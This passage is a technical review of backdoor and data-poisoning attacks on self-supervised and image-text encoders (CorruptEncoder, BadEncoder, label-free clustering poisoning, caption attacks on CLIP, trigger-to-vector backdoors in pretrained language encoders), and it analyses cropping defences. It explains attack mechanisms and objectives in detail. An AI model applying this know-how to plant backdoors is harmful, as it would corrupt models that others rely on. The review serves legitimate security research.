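A poisoned image in CorruptEncoder contains a dog, a trigger and a shadow image, and two random crops can capture different combinations of these. If both crops show only the dog, the encoder learns about dogs but not the trigger. If both show the trigger, it learns to give triggered images similar features, which clusters those features together but doesn't place them near those of Rottweilers. If one crop shows the dog and the other shows both the dog and the trigger, the encoder can match them by recognising the dog and ignoring the trigger.

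The attacker needs one crop to show the dog without the trigger and the other to show the trigger without the dog. The encoder then cannot match the two by ignoring the trigger. Both crops may include parts of the shadow image, but that image changes from one poisoned image to the next. The dog and the trigger recur, so the encoder can match such crops most reliably by giving the trigger the features of a Rottweiler.

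This may also explain why SSL-Backdoor failed when the trigger was visible in only one of the two views, a result that seems to contradict CorruptEncoder's. In SSL-Backdoor, both views came from a picture of the target class, so the encoder could match them by the dog alone. The encoder can't match CorruptEncoder's useful crops that way.

Zhang and colleagues write the probability of getting a useful pair as

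$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_{0}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where

- $s$ is the size of the crops, which varies evenly between 0 and the largest possible size, $S$;
- $p_1(s)$ is the probability that a crop of that size lies entirely within the reference object;
- $p_2(s)$ is the probability that a crop of that size contains the whole trigger and no part of the object.

Changing the crop size tends to raise one probability and lower the other, because small crops may be too small to contain the trigger and large crops rarely fit inside the object. Zhang and colleagues arrange each poisoned image to make $p$ as large as they can, and in their experiments the attack was most successful where the calculated probability was highest.

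The probability doesn't have to be high, because the victim trains on the same images many times. In the experiments, training passes over the data 200 times, so 650 poisoned images produce 130,000 pairs of crops. Even if only one pair in twenty were useful, the encoder would still train on 6,500 pairs that could link the trigger to one of the three objects.

Reusing photographs can make poisoned images easier to find. Liu and colleagues note that with few reference samples, their method produces duplicate images, which a careful laboratory could delete. CorruptEncoder varies its shadow images, which makes exact duplicates less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested PatchSearch, a defence that looks for images containing a patch that behaves like a trigger. It found 84 percent of the poisoned images from SSL-Backdoor but only 37 percent of those from CorruptEncoder.

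### Testing the explanation by changing the crops

If the attack depends on crops that separate the object from the trigger, preventing such crops should stop it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing pre-training in several ways. In *localized cropping*, a defence they propose, the training program takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region slightly and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. The two crops are then so close together that they usually show the same things. The table gives the results for the different changes.

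| Change to pre-training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| No distortions except random cropping | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |

The attack's failure without random cropping is weak evidence by itself, because the classifier's accuracy also halves. A classifier that inaccurate might misclassify the reference samples regardless of what the encoder had learned about the trigger. Liu and colleagues' results for PoisonedEncoder have the same problem. Without random cropping, the attack's success rate fell from 80 to 10 percent, but accuracy also fell from 71.5 to 39.1 percent.

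The other rows show that a general loss of quality cannot explain why the attack fails. When Zhang and colleagues kept random cropping but removed the other distortions, such as blurring and changes of colour, accuracy fell by more than 16 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 69.3 percent of the time. With localized cropping at 20 percent, accuracy fell by only about five points, yet the attack succeeded no more often than it would by chance on a clean encoder trained the same way.

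The defence also weakens as the second crop moves further from the first, with the attack's success rate rising from 0.9 to 17.1 to 84.1 percent. This is good evidence that CorruptEncoder works by separating the object from the trigger. The defence is hard to recommend without reservation, because accuracy also recovers with distance, and a laboratory that keeps the crops close enough to stop the attack has to accept a worse encoder.

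More sophisticated cropping does not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues tried ContrastiveCrop, which finds the main content of an image and crops around it. The attack still succeeded 90.8 percent of the time, because the selected area contained both the object and the trigger. Cropping defences also do not protect against BadEncoder, in which the attacker alters the encoder after pre-training.

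### When the classifier misclassifies the reference samples

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack relies on the downstream classifier recognising the reference samples. They suggest that the attack may fail with three reference objects if those objects mainly show features that several classes share, and they leave open what makes a good reference.

Liu and colleagues found signs of the problem in the original version of PoisonedEncoder, which redirects clean pictures. They tried nine pictures for each target class on STL-10. For most classes, all nine attempts succeeded, but only five succeeded for "monkey" and one for "dog". The classifier was 54 percent accurate on ordinary pictures of monkeys and 50 percent on those of dogs, compared with an average of 71.5 percent.

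An invented example shows how the position of a reference sample affects success. Suppose features lie on a circle, with typical Rottweilers at 0° and typical Dobermanns at 60°. The insurer's classifier assigns each image to the nearer breed, so the boundary is at 30°. The attack pulls the features of triggered images towards those of a reference sample, leaving them spread evenly up to 15° on either side.

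| Position of the reference sample | Range of triggered images | Share classified as Rottweiler |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | −5° to 25° | 100% |
| 20° | 5° to 35° | 83% |
| 35° | 20° to 50° | 33% |

The classifier labels the photograph at 20° a Rottweiler, but the attack fails for one in six triggered images. A reference sample therefore needs to be on the correct side of the boundary and some distance from it. The classifier scores the photograph at 35° as more like a Dobermann than a Rottweiler, but a third of the triggered images are still classified as Rottweilers.

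A more precise attack makes the choice of photograph matter more. If the triggered images spread only 2° on either side, the three success rates become 100, 100 and 0 percent. Most of BadEncoder's results with single photographs are likewise either very high or close to zero. Model tampering can place triggered images very close to the reference sample, but this helps the attacker only if the reference sample lies where the classifier predicts the target class.

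The example also suggests a limit to Jia and colleagues' conclusion that one recognised photograph is enough. An attack that pulls triggered images towards several reference samples at once tends to place those images near the samples' average direction. If the photographs are at 10°, 35° and 50°, the average is about 32°. That is on the Dobermann side of the boundary, even though the classifier recognises one of the three photographs, and the attack's success rate would be about 44 percent.

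Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so errors can point in different directions. If the classifier mistakes one truck for a ship and another for a car, averaging their feature vectors may cancel much of the error and leave what the trucks have in common. This could be why Jia and colleagues' three trucks worked so well together. Liu and colleagues' result for dogs shows that averaging doesn't always work. They used 50 reference samples for that class too, and a classifier with 50 percent accuracy probably recognised about half of them, but eight of the nine attempts failed.

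Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CorruptEncoder+, which uses a few additional photographs of the target class as *support images*. The attacker combines a support image with one of the original reference samples in a single file, without a trigger. Random crops then make the encoder pull the reference sample towards the other members of its class. The attacker is trying to increase

$$s(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\, s(f_o, f_{\text{cls}})$$

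where $f_o$, $f_e$ and $f_{\text{cls}}$ are the features of the reference object, the trigger and the centre of the target class, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second similarity counts. In the invented example, support images might move a reference sample from 20° to 10° and raise success from 83 to 100 percent. BadEncoder holds its reference sample where the clean encoder put it, whether or not that was a good place, whereas support images can improve a poor position.

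Zhang and colleagues tested this on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds on which their classifier was only about 57 percent accurate. Three reference samples alone gave a success rate of 72.1 percent. Adding one support image raised it to 79.7 percent, five to 93.6 percent and ten to 97.9 percent.

The total number of poisoned images stayed at 650, so those made from support images replaced some of the images with the trigger. With five support images, 130 of the 650 had no trigger, yet success rose by more than 21 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number without a trigger to 390, leaving 260 with it, the attack still succeeded 88.4 percent of the time. On this task, the position of the reference samples evidently limited the attack more than the number of triggered images did. Someone also has to find and recognise the support images, which show the target class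 too. Including them, the attacker needed eight target-class photographs to exceed 90 percent success on Pets and thirteen to reach 97.9 percent.

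## Attacks that use no labelled target-class images

Even CorruptEncoder requires the attacker to find three images known to show the target class, such as photographs they recognise as Rottweilers. Several other attacks need no such images, and some of them succeed about as often as attacks that use hundreds. The attacker always gives up something in return, most often the choice of target class.

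### Poisoning a group of similar images

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who offers a doctored copy of a large unlabelled dataset for download. One of their examples is CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells, which an attacker with no training in biology could not sort into classes.

As in SSL-Backdoor, the trigger should appear on images of a single class. The attacker tries to find images that share a class without knowing which class it is. They pass the dataset through an ordinary self-supervised encoder and look for images with similar features. Such encoders tend to place images of the same class near each other, so a tight group will often consist mostly of one class.

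The *class consistency rate* (CCR) measures how well this works. It is the share of the chosen images that belong to the most common class among them:

$$\mathrm{CCR} = \max_{c}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$$

where

- $M$ is the number of images the attacker chooses to poison;
- $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$;
- $c$ runs over all the classes.

If the attacker chooses 100 images, 87 of Rottweilers and 13 of Dobermanns, the CCR is 87 percent. Calculating it requires the true labels, which the researchers have but the attacker doesn't, so the attacker can't check the CCR of a group before using it.

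The simpler of the two selection methods uses K-means, which divides the images into a fixed number of clusters by repeatedly adjusting the clusters' centres. Large clusters tend to be less consistent, so the attacker draws the poisoned images from the smallest cluster that has enough images. On CIFAR-10, choosing images at random from the whole dataset gives a CCR of about 10 percent, as expected with ten equal classes. The K-means result depends on where the algorithm starts, and one clustering reached 86.93 percent while another reached 45.48 percent. In the worst cases, the CCR was about 20 percent.

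Wang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against SimCLR 98.8 percent of the time with the more consistent clustering and 14.9 percent with randomly chosen images. It also performed poorly with the less consistent clustering.

Their second method, contrastive selection, removes the dependence on a random start. It gives every image $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

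where

- $f$ is the encoder used for the selection;
- $P_x$ is the set of $M$ images most similar to $x$;
- $N_x$ is the set of the next $M$ most similar images.

The attacker finds the image with the highest score and poisons its set $P_x$. The first sum is large when the images in this set are close together, and the second is small when few other images lie just outside it. On ImageNet-100, both sums were necessary. The first alone gave a CCR of 39 percent and the second alone 44 percent, and the attack succeeded less than 4 percent of the time in each case. Using both gave a CCR of 99.7 percent and a success rate of 74.5 percent.

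Wang and colleagues derive this score from information theory, but the derivation is weaker than the results. They let $X$ be an image and $S$ record whether it carries the trigger, and argue that the attacker should maximise the mutual information between the two, which is how much one reveals about the other. Once the attacker has chosen which images to poison, however, each image completely determines $S$. Hence

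$$I(X;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid X) = H(S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(S)$ depends only on the share of images that the attacker poisons. At a poisoning rate of 6 percent, it is about 0.33 bits whether the attacker picks 2,700 trucks or 2,700 unrelated images. The preference for similar images enters only when they replace the mutual information with an estimate based on the encoder's features.

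The table gives their main results. Barlow Twins is another self-supervised method that trains on two views of each image.

| Dataset | Selection | CCR | ASR, SimCLR | ASR, MoCo v2 | ASR, BYOL | ASR, Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 10.7% | 14.9% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 86.9% | 98.8% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 90.4% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
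| ImageNet-100 | Random | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 94.3% | 40.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 99.7% | 74.5% | 50.4% | 72.4% | 73.9% |

Contrastive selection was clearly better than clustering on ImageNet-100, but the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. It also had higher success rates on ImageNet-100 against two newer self-supervised methods, at 55.0 percent against DINO (21.4 percent for clustering) and 69.8 percent against MoCo v3 (36.8 percent for clustering).

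### What labels would add

To measure how much the lack of labels weakened the attack, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on SimCLR with poisoned images that all came from one class. For each method, they used the class that most of its selected images had come from.

| Dataset | Selection method | ASR without labels | ASR with labels, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 98.8% | 99.6% |
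| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.5% | 75.0% |

Compared with attacks that use labels, contrastive selection lost less than one percentage point on ImageNet-100 but about seven on CIFAR-10, and clustering lost 13 on ImageNet-100. The paper's description of the gap as less than one point therefore fits only the first of these results.

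The ImageNet-100 results also show that some classes are easier to attack than others. Clustering trailed contrastive selection by 34 points, and perfect labels closed only 13 points of that gap. Most of the difference therefore came from the class that clustering selected. Unlike an attacker who knows the classes, an attacker without labels can't pick an easier one and has to accept whichever class forms the tightest group.

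These attacks still use many target-class images. The poisoning rates of 6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 percent on ImageNet-100 each equal 60 percent of one class. About 2,440 of the 2,700 poisoned CIFAR-10 images show the same class (a CCR of 90.4 percent). The attacker doesn't need to know what that class is, but does need a copy of the dataset that contains it and a victim who will train on the altered copy, and someone who can only post a few pictures online doesn't have these.

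Not choosing the class limits the attacker less with ordinary photographs than with images they cannot interpret, such as those of cells. Except with random selection, the class that received the most triggered images was always the most common class in the poisoned group. With photographs, the attacker could look at a few images from the group and see that it shows, say, pirate ships, or inspect one group after another until they found Rottweilers. Wang and colleagues do not test this, but it would make their attack targeted and take only a few minutes.

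### Captions in place of images

When an encoder learns from images and captions, the attacker can name the target class in a caption. Training pulls the features of each image towards those of its caption, so if the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a kitchen and captions it "a photo of a Rottweiler", the trigger's features move towards those of that phrase. Carlini and Terzis attacked classifiers that compare each image with a sentence for every class, so the attacker's caption pulled the trigger directly towards the text the classifier used for the target class.

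The insurer instead fits its classifier to the features of dog photographs, so the trigger's features have to be close to those of Rottweiler photographs. Moving them towards the features of the word "Rottweiler" achieves this only if the encoder has learned to associate the word with photographs of the breed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the caption attack with a classifier of this second kind. They trained CLIP on half a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a web dataset, and included 500 poisoned pairs. They compared the caption attack with a version of CorruptEncoder that uses both captions and reference images.

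| Target class | ASR, no attack | ASR, captions only | ASR, captions and reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor (a sheepdog) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet (a parrot) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the three failures to the small number of ordinary pairs in the dataset that relate to those classes. The encoder had few examples from which to learn to connect the word "lorikeet" with pictures of lorikeets, so an attack that relied on the word failed. On this account, the caption attack still depends on target-class images, but the victim supplies them by training on enough captioned pictures of the class.

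CorruptEncoder partly connects the trigger to real images of the target class. Half of its poisoned pairs combine the trigger with a caption naming the class, as before. The other half contain no trigger and pair a reference object, such as a dog, with the same kind of caption. Training moves the embeddings of both the trigger and the reference object towards that of the class name, which links the two indirectly.

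Such a bridge is only as good as its weaker half. If the trigger has a cosine similarity of $a$ to the phrase and the reference object has a similarity of $b$, the lowest possible similarity between the trigger and the object is

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 (invented values), the trigger and the dog must have a similarity of at least 0.62. If the encoder has barely learned the word and $b$ is 0.3, the bound falls to about −0.15. The trigger might then have little similarity to the dog, however closely it matches the phrase. Adding more triggered images would raise $a$ but not $b$.

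The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. The five classes differ in more than their number of captioned images, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary that number for a single class. The evidence would be much stronger if they had added ordinary captioned images of Rottweilers in stages and the caption attack had begun to work. It is also unclear why the two dog classes remained harder to target than the lorikeet after the reference images were added. One possible reason is that dog breeds look alike, so a trigger placed near one breed may easily end up among images of another.

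In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported a better result with captions. They added the trigger to 250 ordinary images and paired them with sentences describing the target class. The training data was a 50,000-pair sample of Conceptual Captions, which makes the poisoning rate 0.5 percent, although they give it as 0.05 percent. They tested the encoders on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
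|---|---|---|
| CLIP, already trained and then fine-tuned | 60.2% | 100.0% |
| SigLIP, already trained and then fine-tuned | 65.1% | 99.0% |
| CLIP, trained from scratch | 16.2% | 93.1% |

SigLIP is a similar image-text encoder. The first two encoders had trained on far larger datasets before the attack, so they had probably already learned the target class's name. This would remove the obstacle that Rottweilers and lorikeets presented in the earlier test.

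The third encoder's result is more surprising because the encoder classified only 16.2 percent of ordinary images correctly. It would be odd if it reliably grouped triggered images with photographs it could barely tell apart. The result is easier to understand if the classifier compared images with sentences, the usual way to use CLIP, because the trigger then only had to match a sentence. These success rates therefore don't show that captions would be enough against a classifier like the insurer's when the target class is rare in the training data.

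Chen and colleagues also found that target-class images could weaken the attack. When they used them in the poisoned pairs, the success rate was 87.1 percent instead of 100 percent. This seems to conflict with the results for Rottweilers, probably because the images were used differently. If a picture of a Rottweiler carries both the trigger and the caption "Rottweiler", the encoder can match the caption by recognising the dog and ignore the trigger. With a picture of a kitchen, it has to use the trigger. In CorruptEncoder, the encoder learns what the word means from reference images that have no trigger.

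An attacker who relies on captions can still choose the target class. However, the method works only against encoders that were trained on image-text pairs and have learned the name of the class. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for common objects and large public encoders.

### Triggers tied to an arbitrary vector

An attacker who can alter the encoder has another way to avoid reference samples, which is to stop aiming at a class. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, developed attacks of this kind on language encoders, which turn text into feature vectors. The trigger can be a rare word. The attacker picks an arbitrary vector and trains the encoder to produce it for any text that contains the trigger, while keeping its behaviour on other text much the same.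 In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert f'(x \oplus r) - v \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f'(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Again, $f$ and $f'$ are the clean and altered encoders, and $x \oplus r$ is the text $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker chooses the vector $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the encoder's ordinary behaviour.

BadEncoder uses a similar objective, with the features of a reference sample in place of $v$. An attacker who uses an arbitrary vector instead of those features doesn't have to find examples of the target class or rely on the classifier to recognise them.

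A classifier assigns some label to every vector, including $v$. If every triggered text has nearly the same features, nearly all of them will receive the same label. The attacker doesn't know in advance which label, because someone else has yet to train the classifier. They can find out later by submitting a text with the trigger, but may never find out if they cannot query the classifier.

Planting several triggers with different vectors gives the attacker more labels to choose from. This works particularly well when there are two classes. Suppose a linear classifier chooses the first class when $w \cdot v + b$ is positive and the second when it is negative. If $w \cdot v$ is 2 and $b$ is 0.5, a trigger with vector $v$ scores 2.5 and produces the first class, while a trigger with vector $-v$ scores −1.5 and produces the second. The pair covers both classes whenever $|w \cdot v| > |b|$.

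When there are many classes, the attacker needs luck or many triggers to obtain a particular one. If each trigger were equally likely to produce any class, six triggers would give a 47 percent chance of obtaining a particular class out of ten, but only a 6 percent chance out of 100. An arbitrary vector may also lie far from the features of any real text, in a region where the classifier could assign most points to a few classes. Extra triggers would then improve the attacker's chances less than in this calculation.

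*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* tests its attack on image models as well as text models. An attacker could use it to plant a trigger that always makes the insurer's classifier predict the same breed. The attacker could not learn whether that breed was the Rottweiler until the insurer had built the classifier. If the insurer also trained the encoder further on its own photographs, the trigger's features might change, which could change the predicted breed.

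### Attacks that only degrade predictions

In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker only wants the classifier to be wrong when the trigger appears. The attack has no target class, so the attacker needs no images of one. Researchers measure its success by how far accuracy falls on triggered images.

Wang and colleagues present causing errors of any kind as the natural goal for an attacker without labels. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the clustering attack left the classifier 87.0 percent accurate on clean images and 11.0 percent accurate on triggered ones. When they poisoned randomly chosen images instead, accuracy on triggered images was still 68.5 percent. On ImageNet-100, random selection reduced accuracy by less than four points. Choosing images of one class therefore matters even to an attacker who doesn't care which wrong answers the classifier gives.

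An attack can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy without making it assign most triggered images to one class. When Wang and colleagues used clustering against Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.1 to 40.3 percent, but no single class received more than about 20 percent of the triggered images from other classes. The method therefore failed as a targeted attack but was effective as an untargeted one.

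They also tested encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with a downstream classifier for CIFAR-10, which has different classes. Their attack reduced accuracy from 68.0 to 45.8 percent. The attack of Saha and colleagues, which uses labels, reduced it from 69.5 to 47.8 percent, so knowing the labels gave no visible advantage in this test. Some of the loss in both cases may come from the trigger covering part of the picture, but the comparison doesn't include a clean encoder to check this.

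*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes another untargeted attack, on networks that sort unlabelled images into groups without a downstream classifier. Contrastive training first gives triggered images similar features, and a second part of the training objective then reinforces their assignment to the same groups. The attack aims to disrupt the grouping, and its success is measured by the fall in clustering accuracy, which is roughly the share of images placed in the right group.

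With 10 percent of the training images poisoned, accuracy on ImageNet-10, a dataset of ten ImageNet classes, was 88.4 percent on clean images and 73.3 percent on triggered ones. On STL-10, accuracy was 76.5 percent on clean images and 10.4 percent on triggered ones. The same triggers lowered the accuracy of a network trained without poisoned images by at most half a percentage point, so the larger drops cannot be explained by the triggers covering part of the picture.

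The paper states that the attacker has no access to labels, but its main experiments use them. The researchers gave each class its own trigger during training, which requires labels, and then tested images with triggers from the wrong classes. Poisoning only one class of ImageNet-10 reduced accuracy from 89.3 to 80.5 percent, but this also required knowing which images belonged to that class. The paper shows that triggers can disrupt clustering, but leaves open how well the attack would work without labels. An attacker without labels could put the triggers on random images, or could first look for groups of similar images, as Wang and colleagues did. In their experiments, random selection did much less damage.

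*FIDA*, the attack on facial encoders, is targeted, although the "feature instability" in its name might suggest otherwise. The attacker uses a few reference images of faces with the target attribute to get a particular prediction from classifiers of age, emotion or race. The instability is meant to evade defences that add noise to an image and check whether its features stay suspiciously constant.

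## Whether reference images must resemble the downstream data

An attacker normally cannot see the downstream classifier's training data, so they would probably find their reference samples with a web search. Several papers describe the attacker this way but then take the reference samples from the downstream dataset. The source of the samples could matter a great deal, because the attack depends on the classifier recognising them, and classifiers are most reliable on images like those they were trained on.

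CorruptEncoder is the clearest case. As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can search the Internet but take their three reference images from the downstream test split. Even though the classifier never trains on those three, the attacker gains something that a web search would not provide. A classifier's accuracy on the test split is also the chance that it recognises a picture drawn at random from that split. If the accuracy is $a$, the chance that it recognises at least one of three such pictures is

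$$1-(1-a)^3$$

The classifier was 61.2 percent accurate in the main experiment, so the chance is about 94 percent if the target class is about as easy to classify as the average class. For photographs from elsewhere, $a$ is unknown. The chance would be 78 percent if the classifier recognised 40 percent of web photographs, and 49 percent if it recognised 20 percent.

### Where the reference samples came from

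The table compares the source that each paper allows the attacker with the source that its authors used.

| Attack | Source the attacker is assumed to use | Source in the experiments | Source overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | The Internet | The Internet, usually one image per target class | No |
| CorruptEncoder (Zhang and colleagues) | The Internet or other sources | Test split of the downstream dataset | Yes |
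| SSL-Backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | Images already in the pre-training data | The same | Yes |
| BLTO (Sun and colleagues) | Public sources | The pre-training data, which has the same classes as the downstream task | Yes |
| Noisy Alignment, main tests (Chen and colleagues) | A small collected set | Apparently the pre-training distribution | Apparently yes |
| Noisy Alignment, shift tests (Chen and colleagues) | A small collected set | Another dataset, apparently also the downstream one | Apparently yes |

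Taking reference images from the downstream dataset does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Zhang and colleagues also ran SSL-Backdoor and CTRL with 650 such images each, which they describe as an advantage for these older attacks. Across four downstream tasks, SSL-Backdoor succeeded 1 to 14 percent of the time and CTRL 18 to 35 percent. CorruptEncoder reached 72 to 96 percent with three images.

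In one comparison, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder used the same three reference images. When the target class was Rottweiler, PoisonedEncoder succeeded 7.3 percent of the time and CorruptEncoder 90.6 percent. The gap must therefore come from how each attack combines the images with the trigger.

### How a mismatch could weaken the attack

Suppose an attack works as intended and gives every triggered image the average feature vector of the reference samples, $v$. A linear classifier then prefers the target class $t$ to a rival class $k$ when

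$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot v + (b_t - b_k) > 0$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset for each class. The left side is the *margin*. The vector $v$ can be split into three parts:

$$v = m + d + e$$

where

- $m$ is the average feature vector of the target class in the downstream data;
- $d$ is the shift, the difference that all the attacker's photographs share because they come from another source;
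- $e$ is the average of the peculiarities of the individual photographs.

The shift harms the attack only if it changes the margin. Web photographs might be brighter than the insurer's portraits, for example, but brightness does not make a Rottweiler look more like a Dobermann. Contrastive pre-training also distorts colours and crops images at random, so the encoder probably learns to ignore some of these differences. The attacker would have a bigger problem if most of the web photographs showed puppies and the encoder placed Rottweiler puppies near another breed.

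Collecting more photographs reduces $e$ but not $d$. In an invented example, a typical downstream Rottweiler has a margin of 1 over the nearest rival. The peculiarities of one photograph change the margin by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.6. The table shows the chance that the classifier assigns the triggered images to Rottweiler.

| Effect of the shift on the margin | One photograph | Nine photographs |
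|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | over 99.9% |
| −0.4 | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1.2 | 37% | 16% |

Extra photographs help almost as much when they differ slightly from the downstream data as when they match it, but if the shift is large, they make the attack less likely to work. Their average then lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and averaging removes the chance that a single unusual photograph could have landed on the right side. An attacker would do better to collect photographs from several unrelated websites, whose shifts might partly cancel.

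CorruptEncoder uses only the object cut out of each reference image, which may remove much of the background difference between dogs in parks and dogs in a studio. Differences in age, pose or resolution would remain.

Adding support images, as CorruptEncoder+ does, would not remove the shift if they came from the same website as the reference samples. Support images pull a reference sample towards the rest of its class. In CorruptEncoder+, they also came from the test split of the downstream dataset, so they pulled the sample towards the class's average in that dataset. Support images from the website would pull it towards the website's average instead.

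### Reference samples from the web

BadEncoder is the only attack in the table tested with reference images that its developers collected from the Internet. Jia and colleagues used one image for each default target class: an airplane, a truck, a priority road sign and the digit one. The downstream datasets included GTSRB, which has 43 categories of traffic signs, and SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers.

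| Pre-training data | Downstream data | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, one web image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% |

The SVHN figures for a clean encoder are high because the target class is the most common digit. The other rows have low baselines, so they clearly show that model tampering can work without source overlap.

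These experiments do not show how often a reference image from the web would work, because, as described earlier, they use only reference samples that the classifier recognises. That leaves out the cases in which a mismatch would make the attack fail. The three trucks that Jia and colleagues tried separately also came from the web, and the classifier misclassified two of them. It was 76 percent accurate on STL-10's own test images. If web photographs of trucks were as easy to classify as those images, it would misclassify two or more out of three only about 14 percent of the time. This weakly suggests that web photographs are harder, but the sample is tiny, the classifier's accuracy on trucks may differ from its average, and Jia and colleagues may have chosen these trucks to illustrate the problem.

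The small size of the images may also have helped. The encoders in these tests took 32 by 32 pixel images, and most differences in photographic quality disappear at that size. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack on Google's ImageNet encoder used 224 by 224 pixel images and still almost always succeeded with one web image per task.

The choice of target classes is a more serious concern. Manufacturers make road signs to a standard design, so a priority sign on a website looks much like one in GTSRB. Trucks and airplanes vary more, but the classifier only has to separate them from a few very different classes. Each dog breed varies a great deal and resembles other breeds, and Jia and colleagues did not test web images on a task of that kind.

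The attack also worked on classifiers that have no downstream training images. CLIP can classify a picture by matching it to a sentence for each class, so the attacker has no labelled dataset to take reference images from. Again using one web image per task, the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on traffic signs, almost always on STL-10 and always on house numbers.

Two of these classifiers were very poor, identifying only about 30 percent of ordinary traffic signs and 11 percent of ordinary digits. The attack result for digits means little, since the classifier on the clean encoder already assigned 54 percent of triggered images to the target digit. The result for signs is more informative, because the corresponding rate for the target, a stop sign, was only 2 percent. One suitable picture from the web was enough for that attack to succeed, perhaps because a classifier that fails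 on most classes may still recognise a particular picture of a distinctive sign.

Stealthier attacks might work less well with an unusual reference photograph. Dai and colleagues describe DRUPE, a model-tampering attack by Tao and colleagues (2024) that makes the features of triggered images follow the same distribution as those of ordinary images, which hides them from defences that look for clusters. If triggered images spread more widely around a reference photograph that lies near a class boundary, more of them will cross into the neighbouring class, and the attacker would need a more typical photograph.

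### Shadow images from another distribution

Jia and colleagues systematically tested a distribution shift in the shadow images, but not in the reference samples. They pre-trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 and tried three sets of 10,000 shadow images: a subset of the pre-training images, CIFAR-10 images that the encoder had not seen, and images from Food101, a dataset of food photographs.

| Shadow images | ASR, GTSRB | ASR, SVHN | ASR, STL-10 |
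|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training images | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 97.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Food photographs | 93.3% | 84.8% | 98.2% |

Attack success fell by less than one percentage point when the attacker used new shadow images from the same distribution. With photographs of food, it fell by between one and five points on two tasks and by 13.5 on house numbers. Clean accuracy stayed close to its original level or rose slightly, so unrelated shadow images also preserved the encoder's ordinary behaviour.

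Jia and colleagues do not explain why the attack's success fell most on house numbers. The difference between food and digits is not enough to explain this, because the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 also look nothing like digits and worked well as shadow images for the same task. Perhaps an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 gives photographs of food a narrow range of features, so the attacker trains the trigger on only a small part of feature space.

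Their attack on CLIP is further evidence that the shadow images need not match the pre-training data. They did not have that data, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead, and the attack succeeded at least 99.3 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues likewise took the shadow images for their data poisoning attack from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

At least in these two attacks, the attacker can therefore put the trigger on unlabelled images of almost anything. This doesn't show whether almost any photo of a Rottweiler can serve as the reference sample, because that sample determines which class the classifier will predict. The shadow images only have to train the encoder to respond to the trigger whatever image it appears on, and the attacker can use thousands of them.

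### Noisy Alignment on other datasets

Chen and colleagues report a test they call "reference distribution shift". They pre-trained encoders on ImageNet-100 and took the reference samples from three other datasets: STL-10, CIFAR-10, and a set of 100 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-100. The first row of the table gives the result of their main experiment for comparison.

| Reference samples from | Clean accuracy, MoCo v2 | ASR, MoCo v2 | Clean accuracy, SimSiam | ASR, SimSiam |
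|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (main experiment) | 68.3% | 84.8% | 66.5% | 97.1% |
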